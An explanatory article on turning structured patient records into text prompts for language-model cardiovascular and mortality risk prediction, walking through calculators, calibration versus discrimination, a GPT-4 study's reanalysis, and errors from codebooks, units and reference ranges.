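# Turning Patient Records into Prose Prompts for Language-Model Risk Prediction, and How the Wording Affects Reliability

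## Clinical risk prediction and the idea of asking a language model

A clinical risk estimate is the probability that a person will have some medical event within a stated time. Intensive care doctors estimate a patient's chance of dying in hospital, and general practitioners estimate a healthy person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Ten-year cardiovascular risk is a good example because doctors have used it for decades and the equations are public. Cardiovascular disease caused an estimated 19.8 million deaths in 2022. It usually starts years before the first heart attack or stroke, according to *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (van Daalen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Doctors who identify the people at highest risk during those years can offer them a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug), blood pressure treatment or help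 quitting smoking.

Doctors normally estimate a patient's risk with a calculator, meaning a published equation into which they enter a handful of measurements. In the past few years, researchers have also tried writing the patient's record out as ordinary text, giving it to a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which produces text by predicting the next word fragment) and asking for the risk. They have done this, for instance, with OpenAI's GPT-4 on records from UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 British volunteers. Unlike a calculator's result, the model's answer can depend on how the record is worded.

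### What a calculator does

Take an invented patient. His clinic's database holds him as one row of codes:

| sex | age | sbp | tc | hdl | smk | bpmed | dm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 58 | 148 | 5.9 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

He is a 58-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 148 mmHg, total cholesterol of 5.9 mmol/L and HDL cholesterol (higher levels are associated with lower risk) of 1.1 mmol/L. He smokes, takes blood-pressure medication and does not have diabetes.

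The Pooled Cohort Equations, which came out in 2013 with the guidelines of the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (ACC/AHA), are easy to follow by hand. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute gives every coefficient in NHLBI's *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk* (2013). Its work group pooled 24,626 apparently healthy Americans aged 40 to 79 from long-running studies and fitted separate equations for white women, white men, African American women and African American men. To use the one for white men, convert the patient's cholesterol to American units (228 and 43 mg/dL). Then take the natural logarithms of his age, his blood pressure and both cholesterol values. Multiply each by its coefficient, do the same for his smoking and for a few products of age with the other values, and add everything up. His total is 62.25. The average total among the white men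 in the study was 61.18, and a man with exactly that total had a 91.44% chance of passing ten years without a heart attack, a stroke or a coronary death. So:

$$\text{risk} = 1 - 0.9144^{\,e^{62.25-61.18}} = 1 - 0.9144^{\,2.91} \approx 0.23$$

Changing the smoking code from 1 to 0 lowers the estimate from 23% to 14%. With the codes unchanged, the result is always 23%, whoever does the calculation. Ferreira Santos and Dores (2026), in *Large Language Models in Cardiovascular Prevention*, therefore call such tools deterministic and contrast them with language models, which generate a likely continuation of a text and do not calculate in the same sense.

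Other calculators work in much the same way and give this man quite different numbers.

| Calculator | Fields | Predicted event | His ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham (2008) | Age, sex, total and HDL cholesterol, systolic pressure, blood-pressure treatment, smoking, diabetes | Any cardiovascular disease, including angina and heart failure | 47% |
| Pooled Cohort Equations (2013) | The Framingham fields plus race | Heart attack, stroke or coronary death | 23% as a white man, 28% as an African American man |
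| SCORE2 (2021) | Age, sex, total and HDL cholesterol, systolic pressure, smoking, region of Europe | Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | Depends on the region |
| PREVENT (2023) | The Framingham fields plus kidney function and statin use | Coronary heart disease or stroke | 9.9%, if his kidneys are healthy and he takes no statin |

The Framingham equation comes from the long-running heart study of that name. *General cardiovascular risk profile for use in primary care* (2008) covers 8,491 participants, of whom 1,174 had a first cardiovascular event over twelve years of follow-up. Its coefficients are on a hospital group's web page, Virtua's *Cardiovascular Disease (10-year risk)*. SCORE2 is the European calculator. To build it, the SCORE2 working group and ESC Cardiovascular Risk Collaboration (2021), in *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms*, drew on 677,684 people in 45 studies,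 then adjusted the equations to four regions according to how many people die of cardiovascular disease in each. The adjustment is large. A male smoker of 50 with a systolic pressure of 140, total cholesterol of 5.5 and HDL of 1.3 has a risk of 5.9% in a low-risk country and 14.0% in a very high-risk one. SCORE2 has no field for blood-pressure medication, so one of the eight codes in the row above plays no part in it. (A doctor would use a different version for someone with diabetes.)

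PREVENT replaces the Pooled Cohort Equations in the current American cholesterol guideline, according to the American Heart Association's summary, *Top Things to Know* (2026).

The equations put the same man at 47%, 23% and 9.9% partly because they predict different outcomes. Framingham counts angina and heart failure, and the Pooled Cohort Equations leave both out. The remaining difference comes mostly from the populations behind the equations. As van Daalen and colleagues explain, an estimate combines the person's own values, the relative risk that goes with each value and the average risk of the population used for the equation. Relative risks are similar across countries and decades, so most calculators rank people in roughly the same order, but average risks differ a great deal, so the percentages disagree. The right answer for this patient is therefore less settled than the decimal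 points suggest, even though the arithmetic is sound.

### From a row of codes to a sentence

The same row can be a sentence:

> A 58-year-old man who smokes has a systolic blood pressure of 148 mmHg, a total cholesterol of 5.9 mmol/L and an HDL cholesterol of 1.1 mmol/L. He takes blood-pressure medication and does not have diabetes.

Serialization means writing a structured record out as text that a language model can read. The sentence above is one rendering of the record, meaning one of the many texts it could be turned into. "Male, 58. Current smoker. BP 148 systolic, on treatment. TC 5.9, HDL 1.1. No diabetes" is another rendering of the same patient. The researcher adds a question below the rendering, such as "What is the probability, in percent, that this man will have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years?" If the model has not been trained on this task and the prompt includes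 no solved cases, its answer is a zero-shot prediction.

*Mind the data gap* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2025) listed each hospital patient's laboratory results as text, asked ten language models for the probability of death in hospital, of a stay longer than seven days and of readmission within 30 days, and read the figure out of each reply. The models were not given the death rate for such patients. Their correct predictions come from medical text in their original training, where words like "creatinine" and "smoker" appear near descriptions of what happens to people, so the names of the fields matter. Renaming the cholesterol column "x3" would not affect a conventional equation, but it would remove most of the information a language model relies on.

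The most practical reason to ask a language model for a risk estimate is that doing so requires no training data. PREVENT was developed from the records of some 3.3 million adults, and the Framingham researchers followed people for twelve years. Few hospitals could do anything similar for a rare complication or a new ward, but they could write a prompt in an afternoon.

A prompt can also include risk factors that a calculator leaves out. The SCORE2 equations have no inputs for a father's early heart attack, sleep apnoea or severe mental illness, though the European Atherosclerosis Society's *SCORE2 & SCORE2-OP*, a guide to the calculator, includes all three among the factors a doctor should weigh in addition to the score. Convenience is another reason to consider prompts. Ferreira Santos and Dores cite international surveys in which fewer than half of physicians regularly use a validated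 cardiovascular calculator, and much of the information a calculator needs is scattered through the electronic record, some of it in free-text notes.

The row above has no column for race, so nobody can run the Pooled Cohort Equations on this man without adding a fact. It also has no measure of kidney function, which PREVENT requires. The 9.9% in the table assumes an estimated filtration rate of 90 mL/min/1.73 m². A rate of 75 gives 10.1%, which moves him from intermediate to high risk in the 2026 American guideline. A language model will usually return a figure even without the kidney result, but this is a doubtful advantage because the figure doesn't show that anything was missing. A calculator gives no number when a required field is empty, so the doctor notices the gap.

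### Ranking people and getting the percentage right

A risk estimate can be good in two separate ways, and reporting only one of them causes much confusion about language models.

Discrimination is how well the scores rank people who go on to have the event above people who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Cardiologists often report a closely related measure on the same scale, the C statistic. The Framingham equation had a C statistic of 0.763 in men and 0.793 in women.

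Calibration is whether the percentages are true. Among people with a predicted risk of 10%, about one in ten should have the event. A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the patients into B bins by predicted risk, take the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of patients who actually had the event, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

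$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\bar{p}_b - o_b\,\right|$$

Here N is the number of patients, n_b the number in bin b, p̄_b their average predicted risk and o_b the share who had the event. An ECE of 0.10 means predicted risks differ from observed event rates by ten percentage points on average across the bins, weighted by the number of patients in each.

Doctors usually act on the percentage by comparing it with a threshold, above which they class the patient as high risk or change the treatment. For SCORE2, the European bands are below 2% (low), 2% to under 10% (moderate), 10% to under 20% (high) and 20% or more (very high). The American cut-offs for PREVENT are lower, at 3%, 5% and 10%. The European Atherosclerosis Society rightly warns that risk is a continuum and that relying on thresholds alone can put people in arbitrary categories, but the cut-offs still influence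 many prescriptions.

The following invented example has 500 patients in five groups of 100. Calculator A is perfectly calibrated. Calculator B adds 10 points to everybody.

| Group (100 people each) | Had the event | Risk from A | Risk from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4% | 14% |
| 2 | 8 | 8% | 18% |
| 3 | 12 | 12% | 22% |
| 4 | 16 | 16% | 26% |
| 5 | 30 | 30% | 40% |
| **AUROC** | | 0.70 | 0.70 |
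| **ECE** | | 0 | 0.10 |
| **People at or above 20%** | | 100 | 300 |

The AUROC cannot change, because adding the same amount to every score keeps the patients in the same order, as halving every score would. The ECE rises from zero to ten percentage points. Groups 3 and 4 cross the 20% threshold, which puts 200 more people in the very high band, 172 of whom had no event. Conversely, a program that answered 14% for all 500 patients would have an ECE of zero, since 70 of them had the event, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and it would be useless for deciding whom to treat.

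Real calculators can rank people reasonably well and still overestimate their risk. MDCalc, an online library of medical calculators, reports a 2019 meta-analysis that pooled 30 validations of the Pooled Cohort Equations in men. The C statistic was 0.70, which is respectable for this kind of tool, but only 66 events occurred for every 100 the equations predicted. According to MDCalc's page on PREVENT, the newer equations rank people about as well as the old ones and are better calibrated, with estimates generally 40% to 50% lower for the same person.

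Now suppose the extra 10 points come from rewriting the prompt's list of values as a paragraph, which raises all of the language model's answers equally. The two prompts would have the same AUROC, yet two-fifths of the patients in the invented table would cross the 20% threshold. A change of wording could also raise some patients' predicted risks and lower others', which would make the ranking worse too.

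Some changes in wording should not affect a risk estimate. A total cholesterol of 5.9 mmol/L is the same as one of 228 mg/dL, and it should make no difference whether smoking comes before or after blood pressure, or whether a patient "smokes" or "is a current smoker". Other changes alter the facts, so a different estimate may be correct. A text that leaves out diabetes gives a reader less information than one that rules it out, and "high blood pressure" is vaguer than 148 mmHg. The Pooled Cohort Equations avoid this problem because they take no text as input. A language model works only from the text, so its estimate may change with the wording even when the facts do not, and the only way to find out is to vary the wording and compare the estimates.

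## One study from start to finish: GPT-4 and ten-year cardiovascular risk

In 2023 a group at Yonsei University in South Korea turned database records into prompts and had GPT-4 estimate ten-year cardiovascular risk for more than 53,000 people whose health over those ten years was already on record. Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of GPT-4 for 10-year cardiovascular risk prediction*, describe it as the first quantitative test of GPT-4 on this task. They used the June 2023 version, which is several generations old, so its scores don't describe current models. The study is still useful because the group published enough numbers for a reader to check separately how well GPT-4 ranked people by risk and how accurate its percentages were, and the two checks give very different results.

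### From two databases to one percentage per person

The larger cohort came from UK Biobank, which recruited volunteers between 2006 and 2010. From 502,396 participants the group dropped 103,817 whose records lacked a value they needed. They then drew 50,000 people at random from the rest and removed 2,532 who had already had a heart attack or stroke, which left 47,468. Over the next ten years 3,136 (6.6%) had a heart attack or an ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery). The second cohort came from the Korean Genome and Epidemiology Study (KoGES). It started with 10,030 people and ended with 5,718, of whom 176 (3.1%) had one of these events. Most of the people excluded from the Korean cohort had no follow-up at ten years. Some of them may have died of the events the study was counting, so the Korean rate could be too low.

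Each prompt contained twelve fields: age, sex, diabetes, hypertension, smoking, total cholesterol, LDL cholesterol (the kind that statins lower), HDL cholesterol, triglycerides (another blood fat), systolic and diastolic blood pressure, and body mass index. The invented man of 58 has only eight of them. His row has no LDL, triglycerides, diastolic pressure or body mass index, so the group would have dropped him, as they dropped about a fifth of UK Biobank. Their results therefore describe people with complete records. (They did test what happens when fields are left out of the prompt, an experiment that belongs with the handling of missing data.)

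The group wrote the twelve values out in sentences and asked, zero-shot, for the ten-year risk as a percentage only. They then extracted the number from each reply with a regular expression, a search pattern that can find, for example, the digits before a percent sign. Asking for a bare number makes that step much safer, because the first percentage in a longer reply might be the benefit of a statin.

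Han and colleagues sent every prompt five times and averaged the answers to estimate each person's risk, which took 265,930 requests per model across the two cohorts. OpenAI charged by the amount of text, and they cited this cost as their reason for sampling 50,000 people instead of using everyone. They also ran the prompts through the older GPT-3.5-turbo and calculated two conventional scores for the same people, Framingham and the ACC/AHA risk score (also called the Pooled Cohort Equations).

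### GPT-4 ranked people about as well as the calculators

In UK Biobank, GPT-4's AUROC was 0.725, compared with 0.728 for Framingham and 0.733 for ACC/AHA. The difference from Framingham was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The difference from ACC/AHA was significant (p < 0.001), but a gap of 0.008 would hardly matter in a clinic.

The paper reports the Korean results inconsistently. The text gives AUROCs of 0.671 for GPT-4 and 0.664 for GPT-3.5-turbo, but the results table reverses them, and the abstract also gives 0.664 for GPT-4. The table is probably right, because its sensitivity of 0.477 for GPT-4 matches the 84 of 176 events that fell in GPT-4's high-risk group. Either way, both models come close to the calculators (0.674 and 0.675), and none of the differences is significant. The table's Korean sensitivity of 0.662 for ACC/AHA looks like a misprint, since the other figures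 in that row imply about 0.06.

GPT-4's estimates also tracked the calculators' estimates from person to person. Their correlation with the ACC/AHA score in UK Biobank was 0.88, while the two calculators correlated with each other at 0.96. GPT-4 may have learned the published equations from its training text and be reproducing them approximately. Alternatively, any sensible weighing of age, sex and blood pressure may put people in much the same order. Median age, for instance, rose from 49 to 57 to 63 across GPT-4's low, middle and high groups. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the guidelines influenced the model, since OpenAI does not publish its training data.

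Two sets of risk scores can be highly correlated and still differ greatly for individual patients. *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain* compares GPT-4's scores for 10,000 simulated cases with those from HEART, a checklist for chest pain in emergency departments. The scores correlated at 0.93, but GPT-4's were spread much more widely.

Other studies using UK Biobank have found weaker zero-shot prediction. Zhi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Logically Predict Myocardial Infarction?*, asked GPT-4 to rate the risk of a heart attack from 0 to 10 for 690 participants, 316 of whom went on to have one. GPT-4's AUROC was 0.69, while conventional machine-learning models that the researchers trained for the task reached 0.76 to 0.79. Lübeck, Wildberger and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction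 from Heterogeneous Data using Large Language Models*, got 0.616 from open models much smaller than GPT-4, and 0.738 after training one of them on about 467,000 patient descriptions.

These figures differ from Han's. Lübeck and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.660 for the ACC/AHA score in UK Biobank, while Han and colleagues report 0.733. An AUROC depends on who is in the sample and what counts as an event, so comparisons between studies mean little. Within Han's study, GPT-4 matched the calculators. Zhi's comparison was harder because it tested GPT-4 against models trained on UK Biobank data.

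### The same 20% threshold flagged very different numbers of people

Han and colleagues used the same cutoff for every score, classing anyone with a risk above 20% as high risk. Sensitivity is the percentage of people with an event whom a score classes as high risk, and specificity is the percentage of people without an event whom it does not. The table converts both into approximate numbers of people in UK Biobank.

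| Score | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Events flagged (of 3,136) | False alarms (of 44,332) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.725 | 0.757 | 0.574 | 2,370 | 18,900 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.706 | 0.308 | 0.879 | 970 | 5,400 |
| Framingham | 0.728 | 0.496 | 0.790 | 1,560 | 9,300 |
| ACC/AHA | 0.733 | 0.211 | 0.935 | 660 | 2,900 |

GPT-4 flagged over three times as many future events as the ACC/AHA score because it put 45% of all participants in the high-risk group. Each additional event it flagged came with about nine additional false alarms. Since the two scores rank people almost equally well, lowering the ACC/AHA threshold until it flagged 45% of people should catch about as many events. The gap in sensitivity comes mostly from GPT-4 giving higher risk estimates. The 20% threshold also puts the ACC/AHA score at a disadvantage, since the ACC/AHA's own scheme has a lower cut-off at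 7.5%.

The two OpenAI models differ just as much in how many people they flagged as high-risk. GPT-3.5-turbo flagged about 13% of participants and GPT-4 flagged 45%, although both received the same facts in the same words and their AUROCs differ by only 0.019. A clinic that used a 20% risk cut-off with GPT-3.5-turbo and then switched to GPT-4 would have more than tripled its high-risk list. Han and colleagues say that anyone using GPT-4 to sort patients would first need to work out suitable cut-offs.

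### GPT-4's percentages were about ten points too high

Han and colleagues do not report calibration, but readers can roughly estimate it from the paper's table of baseline characteristics, which lists the median score and observed event rate for each of GPT-4's three risk groups in UK Biobank.

| GPT-4's group | People | Had the event | GPT-4 median | Framingham median | ACC/AHA median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
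| Low | 15,910 | 1.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| Middle | 10,290 | 4.9% | 15.6% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| High | 21,268 | 11.2% | 27.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |
| **Weighted gap** | | | 10.0 points | 6.3 points | 0.4 points |

The last row follows the recipe for the expected calibration error, with three bins and with medians in place of averages. For GPT-4:

$$\frac{15{,}910 \times 1.3 + 10{,}290 \times 10.7 + 21{,}268 \times 16.1}{47{,}468} \approx 10.0$$

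This estimate is crude because it relies on three wide groups, which come from GPT-4 rather than the calculators. Even so, a typical person in the middle group had a predicted risk of nearly 16%, while 5% of that group had the event.

Part of this gap may come from how the study defined cardiovascular disease. The group described its outcome as heart attacks and ischaemic strokes only. If GPT-4 interpreted the term more broadly, as the Framingham equation does, it would also include angina and heart failure and so predict a higher risk. But the diagnosis codes used for the count also covered chronic ischaemic heart disease, the long-term narrowing of the heart's arteries, so the outcome was broader than described. The definition probably accounts for some of the ten points but not most of them.

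UK Biobank's volunteers are also healthier than the public. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*, found that only 5.5% of the people invited took part. Among men aged 45 to 54, 15% of participants smoked, against 22% in the general population. At ages 70 to 74, participants' death rates were lower than the general population's by 46% in men and 56% in women. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* reports that 4.4% of participants rated their health as poor, against 9.3% of the population eligible to join. GPT-4's input included smoking status, so smoking cannot explain the gap, but factors missing from the twelve fields, such as diet, exercise and income, could.

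Doubling the observed event rates would be a generous allowance for the difference between these people and the general public. The rates would then be 3.2%, 9.9% and 22.3%, and the weighted gap would shrink from 10 points to about 3.6. GPT-4's predictions would still be too high in the middle and high groups, which include two-thirds of the people.

Conventional calculators overpredict risk in this population too, and Framingham's medians in the table are well above the observed rates. Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2023), in *Redefining Digital Health Interfaces with Large Language Models*, checked three of them on 407,605 UK Biobank participants. Framingham predicted 2.5 times as many events as occurred, QRISK3 (the British calculator) 1.9 times and SCORE2 1.6 times. By the rough calculation above, GPT-4 also predicted about 2.5 times too many, so it was about as far off as Framingham,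 which doctors have used for years. The ACC/AHA score comes out almost perfect, which is a little suspicious given how often it overpredicts elsewhere. The effects of the healthy volunteers and the broad diagnosis codes may have cancelled out.

Imrie and colleagues corrected each calculator by multiplying its predictions by a constant, so that the predicted total matched the number of events. Their ranking did not change. The same correction works well on GPT-4. Dividing its three medians by 2.5 gives 1.2%, 6.2% and 10.9%, and the weighted gap falls to about half a point. However, that constant was derived from the same people whose predictions it corrects, and it does not carry over to other populations. In KoGES, GPT-4's medians were 2.2%, 15.8% and 25.1% against observed rates of 1.8%, 3.1% and 5.8%, so the constant would have to be about 3.5. (Framingham would also need a different one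 in each country.) A clinic needs outcomes from its own patients to find the right constant, and the main attraction of asking a language model was doing without such data. Language models also don't always overestimate risk. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* reports that when researchers asked newer models for SCORE2 percentages, the answers were mostly too low.

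### Repeated answers and round numbers

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time because it usually picks each word fragment partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At 0 the model should always pick the most likely fragment, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. Before the main experiment, Han and colleagues sampled 2,000 people and sent each prompt five times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1.0.

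The study measured the spread of the five answers with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. It was 0.087 at temperature 0, 0.179 at 0.4 and 0.290 at 1.0, so the answers varied even at temperature 0 with an identical prompt. For someone whose answers average 20%, the standard deviation would be about 1.7, 3.6 and 5.8 percentage points. Averaging five answers reduces the random part by a factor of about 2.2, to roughly 1.6 points in this example at temperature 0.4. That much variation is tolerable for a person at 5% or 35% but awkward for one at 19%.

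The drawback of low temperatures (0 and 0.2) was that answers bunched around particular values such as 10 and 20, an effect the group calls "streaking". It was stronger in single answers than in five-run averages. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people also often choose a round number when they don't know the exact value, and listeners take multiples of 5 as approximations but a figure like 52 as precise. GPT-4 could easily have learned this habit from human writing, in which case its "20%" is closer to "about one in five" than to the output of an equation.

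The numbers 10 and 20 are also the boundaries of the group's risk categories. They define low risk as under 10%, moderate as 10% to under 20% and high as over 20%, which leaves a person at exactly 20% without a category. This hardly matters for a calculator that gives results like 19.7% or 20.4%, but it could affect how many people are classified when a model often answers 20. Averaging the model's answers helps here too, though in a slightly artificial way, since four answers of 20 and one of 15 average to 19, a figure that looks precise although the model never gave it.

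The group chose a temperature of 0.4 because the AUROC was highest there (0.735, against 0.717 at 1.0) and because their curves for consistency and evenness of spread crossed there on a graph. Neither reason is strong. The two curves are on different scales, so where they cross depends on how the axes are drawn. A sample of 2,000 people would include only about 130 events, which gives each AUROC estimate a standard error of around 0.025, larger than the difference between the best and worst settings. Han and colleagues also call this difference not substantial.

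The 2,000 people used for tuning were also among the 47,468 on whom the group then reported results. Choosing a setting on people who are later part of the test tends to make the results look better than they should. The effect here must be small, since the tuning sample was 4% of the cohort and the group tuned only one setting, but drawing the 2,000 from the several hundred thousand unused participants would have avoided the problem.

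The researchers tried only one prompt, which they acknowledge and which is a more serious limit. The coefficients of variation measure only how much the results vary when the same text goes to the model again, so they don't show how a different prompt would have affected the AUROC, the ten-point gap or the 45% of people above the threshold.

Writing the prompts certainly involved small choices of wording. The group extracted the use of blood-pressure medication from the databases, but listed "hypertension" instead among the model's inputs. These differ, since a person can have untreated high blood pressure, or a normal reading because of medication. The table of baseline characteristics also gives the Korean participants a median total cholesterol of 196 mmol/L, which is impossible. The figure must be in mg/dL, equivalent to about 5.1 mmol/L. The error may be only in the table, but if the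 prompts used the same label, GPT-4 received impossible cholesterol values for the 5,718 Korean participants.

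## Preparing the values: codes, units, reference ranges and repeated measurements

Errors like the cholesterol of 196 mmol/L in Han and colleagues' Korean data can enter a prompt before anyone writes its sentences. A program has to look up what each code means, attach a unit to each number and choose among repeated readings. The researcher also has to decide how much to tell the model about what the numbers mean.

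The Pooled Cohort Equations are a convenient way to gauge mistakes at this stage because they show how much a changed fact should move the estimate. The estimates below assume that the invented 58-year-old man is white.

| Mistake in preparing his record | What the text then says | His ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | Current smoker, no diabetes, cholesterol in mmol/L | 23% |
| Wrong codebook for smoking | "Previous smoker" | 14% |
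| Diabetes code 0 becomes "yes" | "Has diabetes" | 40% |
| Wrong unit on both cholesterol values | "Total cholesterol 5.9 mg/dL, HDL 1.1 mg/dL" | 11% |

### Turning codes into words

His row gives smoking as 1, which his clinic's codebook defines as "current smoker". In UK Biobank, 0 means never, 1 means previous and 2 means current. A program using UK Biobank's codebook would label him a previous smoker, and the Pooled Cohort Equations would then treat him as a non-smoker because they count only current smokers.

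The diabetes mistake is just as easy to make. If a program loads the row from a text file, the 0 may arrive as a character instead of a number, and Python treats any non-empty text as true. A line of code such as "if diabetes, write 'has diabetes'" would then describe every patient in the clinic as diabetic. The resulting sentences are fluent and medically plausible, so someone skimming a few prompts would probably miss the error. Counting the texts that contain "has diabetes" and comparing the total with the database would catch it.

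Numeric codes can make unranked categories look like a scale from mild to severe. *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (2026) uses a heart disease dataset that stores the type of chest pain as a number, and converts it to "typical angina", "atypical angina", "non-anginal pain" or "asymptomatic". Column names need to be spelled out too. *Schema-Adaptive Tabular Representation Learning with LLMs for Generalizable Multimodal Clinical Reasoning* (2026) rewrites the column name "SEX" as "Gender of the subject:". The man's "dm" column needs this more, because doctors use DM for dermatomyositis, a muscle disease, as well as for diabetes.

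Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, measured how much the names contribute. Using MIMIC-IV, a large research database of records from a Boston hospital, they wrote out each patient's history as a list of named events with their values. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open language model, on the histories of about 290,000 patients and then on the outcomes to predict. Finally, they damaged the text in various ways, retrained the model and compared AUROCs.

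| What the model received | Death in intensive care | Death in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Names and values | 0.887 | 0.932 |
| Names without the numerical values | 0.851 | 0.913 |
| Names shuffled among the patient's events | 0.791 | 0.869 |
| A new symbol for each code | 0.772 | 0.871 |
| A meaningless identifier for each name | 0.766 | 0.873 |

Removing the names hurt prediction more than removing every number, which makes sense because the names alone still list the patient's diagnoses, drugs and tests. Shuffling the names, which amounts to using the wrong codebook, was about as bad as removing them.

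This doesn't mean that codes are useless to every kind of model. A much smaller network that Gupta and colleagues trained from scratch on the codes reached 0.866 for death in intensive care, so a model can learn what codes mean if it sees enough patients. A zero-shot prompt gives it no such chance, and a bare code should hurt more there. But names are not sufficient either. An untrained Mistral-7B scored only 0.559 on the same task when prompted with the full text, and no better than 0.627 on any of the four tasks. (Mistral-7B dates from 2023, and stronger models would probably do better.)

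Using names instead of codes also makes it easier to move a method between hospitals. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, compared a model that works on codes with one that works on their descriptions. The code model, trained on Stanford records, could use only 16% of the 50,702 distinct codes in UK Biobank. For the description model, the researchers wrote out the description of every code, had a language model convert the text into a list of numbers and trained a simple classifier on those numbers. Its average AUROC in UK Biobank was 0.751, against 0.736 for the code model. When they restricted the text to the codes that the Stanford model knew, the average fell to 0.743, so roughly half of the advantage came from using the whole record.

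### Stating the units

A blood sugar of 25 is an emergency in either common unit, but the treatment for one emergency would make the other worse. A patient at 25 mg/dL needs sugar at once, while 25 mmol/L is about 450 mg/dL, which is dangerously high. In *Advice for Diabetes Self-Management by ChatGPT Models* (2025), researchers asked several ChatGPT models, "My blood sugar is 25, what should I do?" None of the models checked the unit, and they disagreed about whether the level was too low or too high.

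Leaving out the unit for the invented man's total cholesterol of 5.9 (about 228 in mg/dL) is fairly safe, because no adult outpatient has a total cholesterol of 5.9 mg/dL and a good model could infer the right unit. A wrong unit is worse than a missing one. If only his total cholesterol were mislabelled as mg/dL, the Pooled Cohort Equations would give a risk of 0.6%, which most doctors would question for a 58-year-old smoker. If his HDL were mislabelled too, the errors would partly cancel, because a very low total cholesterol lowers the estimate and a very low HDL raises it. The equations would then give 11%, which looks believable.

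Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the best-known demonstration of the effect of missing units in *Prompting Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Clinical Prediction*. They tested GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024, so the results don't describe current models. The two patient groups were 217 people with COVID-19 at Tongji Hospital in Wuhan, of whom 100 died, and 247 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV, of whom 31 died. The prompt asked for the likelihood of death in hospital as a number between 0 and 1, and allowed the reply "I do not know".

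In one example the group gave GPT-4 three successive results for total protein, 73.2, 68.7 and 64.3, without a unit. GPT-4 cited a normal range of 6.4 to 8.3 g/dL and concluded that the patient was now below it. This makes no sense in those units, since 64.3 g/dL would be almost eight times the upper limit. The results were actually in g/L, for which the same range is 64 to 83, so the latest value was just inside it. When the group added the unit, GPT-4 cited the range in g/L and described the level as normal but falling. (Without units it also quoted a normal range of 7 to 20 mg/dL for urea and then called values of about 5 normal.)

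Newer models handle units better, though not all do so reliably. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested five open-weight systems on 1,000 word problems, each given in its original form and with quantities restated in a smaller unit, such as 200 cm for 2 m. Four of the systems got at least 97% right in both versions. Mistral Small 4 fell from 98% to 70%, and 265 of its answers were wrong by an exact power of ten. These conversions were easy because they only move the decimal point. Converting from mmol/L to mg/dL is harder because the factor depends on the substance, 38.67 for cholesterol and 18 for glucose.

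Language models can also have trouble comparing quantities in different units. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) reports that models comparing quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m seem to compare the numerals and the units separately, without first converting to one scale. Their accuracy drops when the two quantities are close. A prompt that gives the man's cholesterol as 5.9 mmol/L and then mentions a cut-off of 240 mg/dL (6.2 mmol/L) requires this kind of comparison. It is better to have the program do the conversion and give both values in the same unit.

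For some measurements, the unit matters less than the name. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues had models count how often a patient's vital signs met some condition, such as a fast heart rate, and varied how the record presented the vital signs (*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, 2026). Each figure below is the percentage of 201 questions answered correctly.

| Model | Full names and units | Units removed | Names abbreviated | Both changes |
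|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 43.8 | 39.8 | 33.3 | 30.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 59.7 | 57.7 | 53.5 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1 | 81.8 | 80.8 | 79.2 |

The small models' accuracy fell considerably, especially with abbreviations, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell by about three points, or six questions. But vital signs are an easy test of missing units, because a heart rate of 80 can only be beats per minute and almost everyone measures blood pressure in mmHg. Laboratory results are much more ambiguous without units. The two datasets in Zhu and colleagues' study, for example, record glucose in different units, mmol/L in Wuhan and mg/dL in Boston.

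### Adding reference ranges

A reference range gives the values a laboratory expects in healthy people, and most laboratory reports print one beside each result. Zhu and colleagues tested whether including these ranges in the prompt helps GPT-4. They filled gaps in the record with the patient's previous value, then ran the prompt with neither units nor ranges, with each alone, and with both.

| Added to the prompt | AUROC, COVID-19 | No usable answer | AUROC, intensive care | No usable answer |
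|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.736 | 70% | 0.627 | 76% |
| Units | 0.878 | 21% | 0.653 | 51% |
| Reference ranges | 0.836 | 3% | 0.683 | 10% |
| Units and ranges | 0.878 | 5% | 0.710 | 9% |

Units and ranges had their largest effect on whether GPT-4 gave an answer at all. Without them, the group could not extract a prediction for about three-quarters of patients. They scored "I do not know" as 0.5, and patients with identical scores can't be ranked, so some of the gain in AUROC must come from having more answers. A current model that always gives a number would probably gain less.

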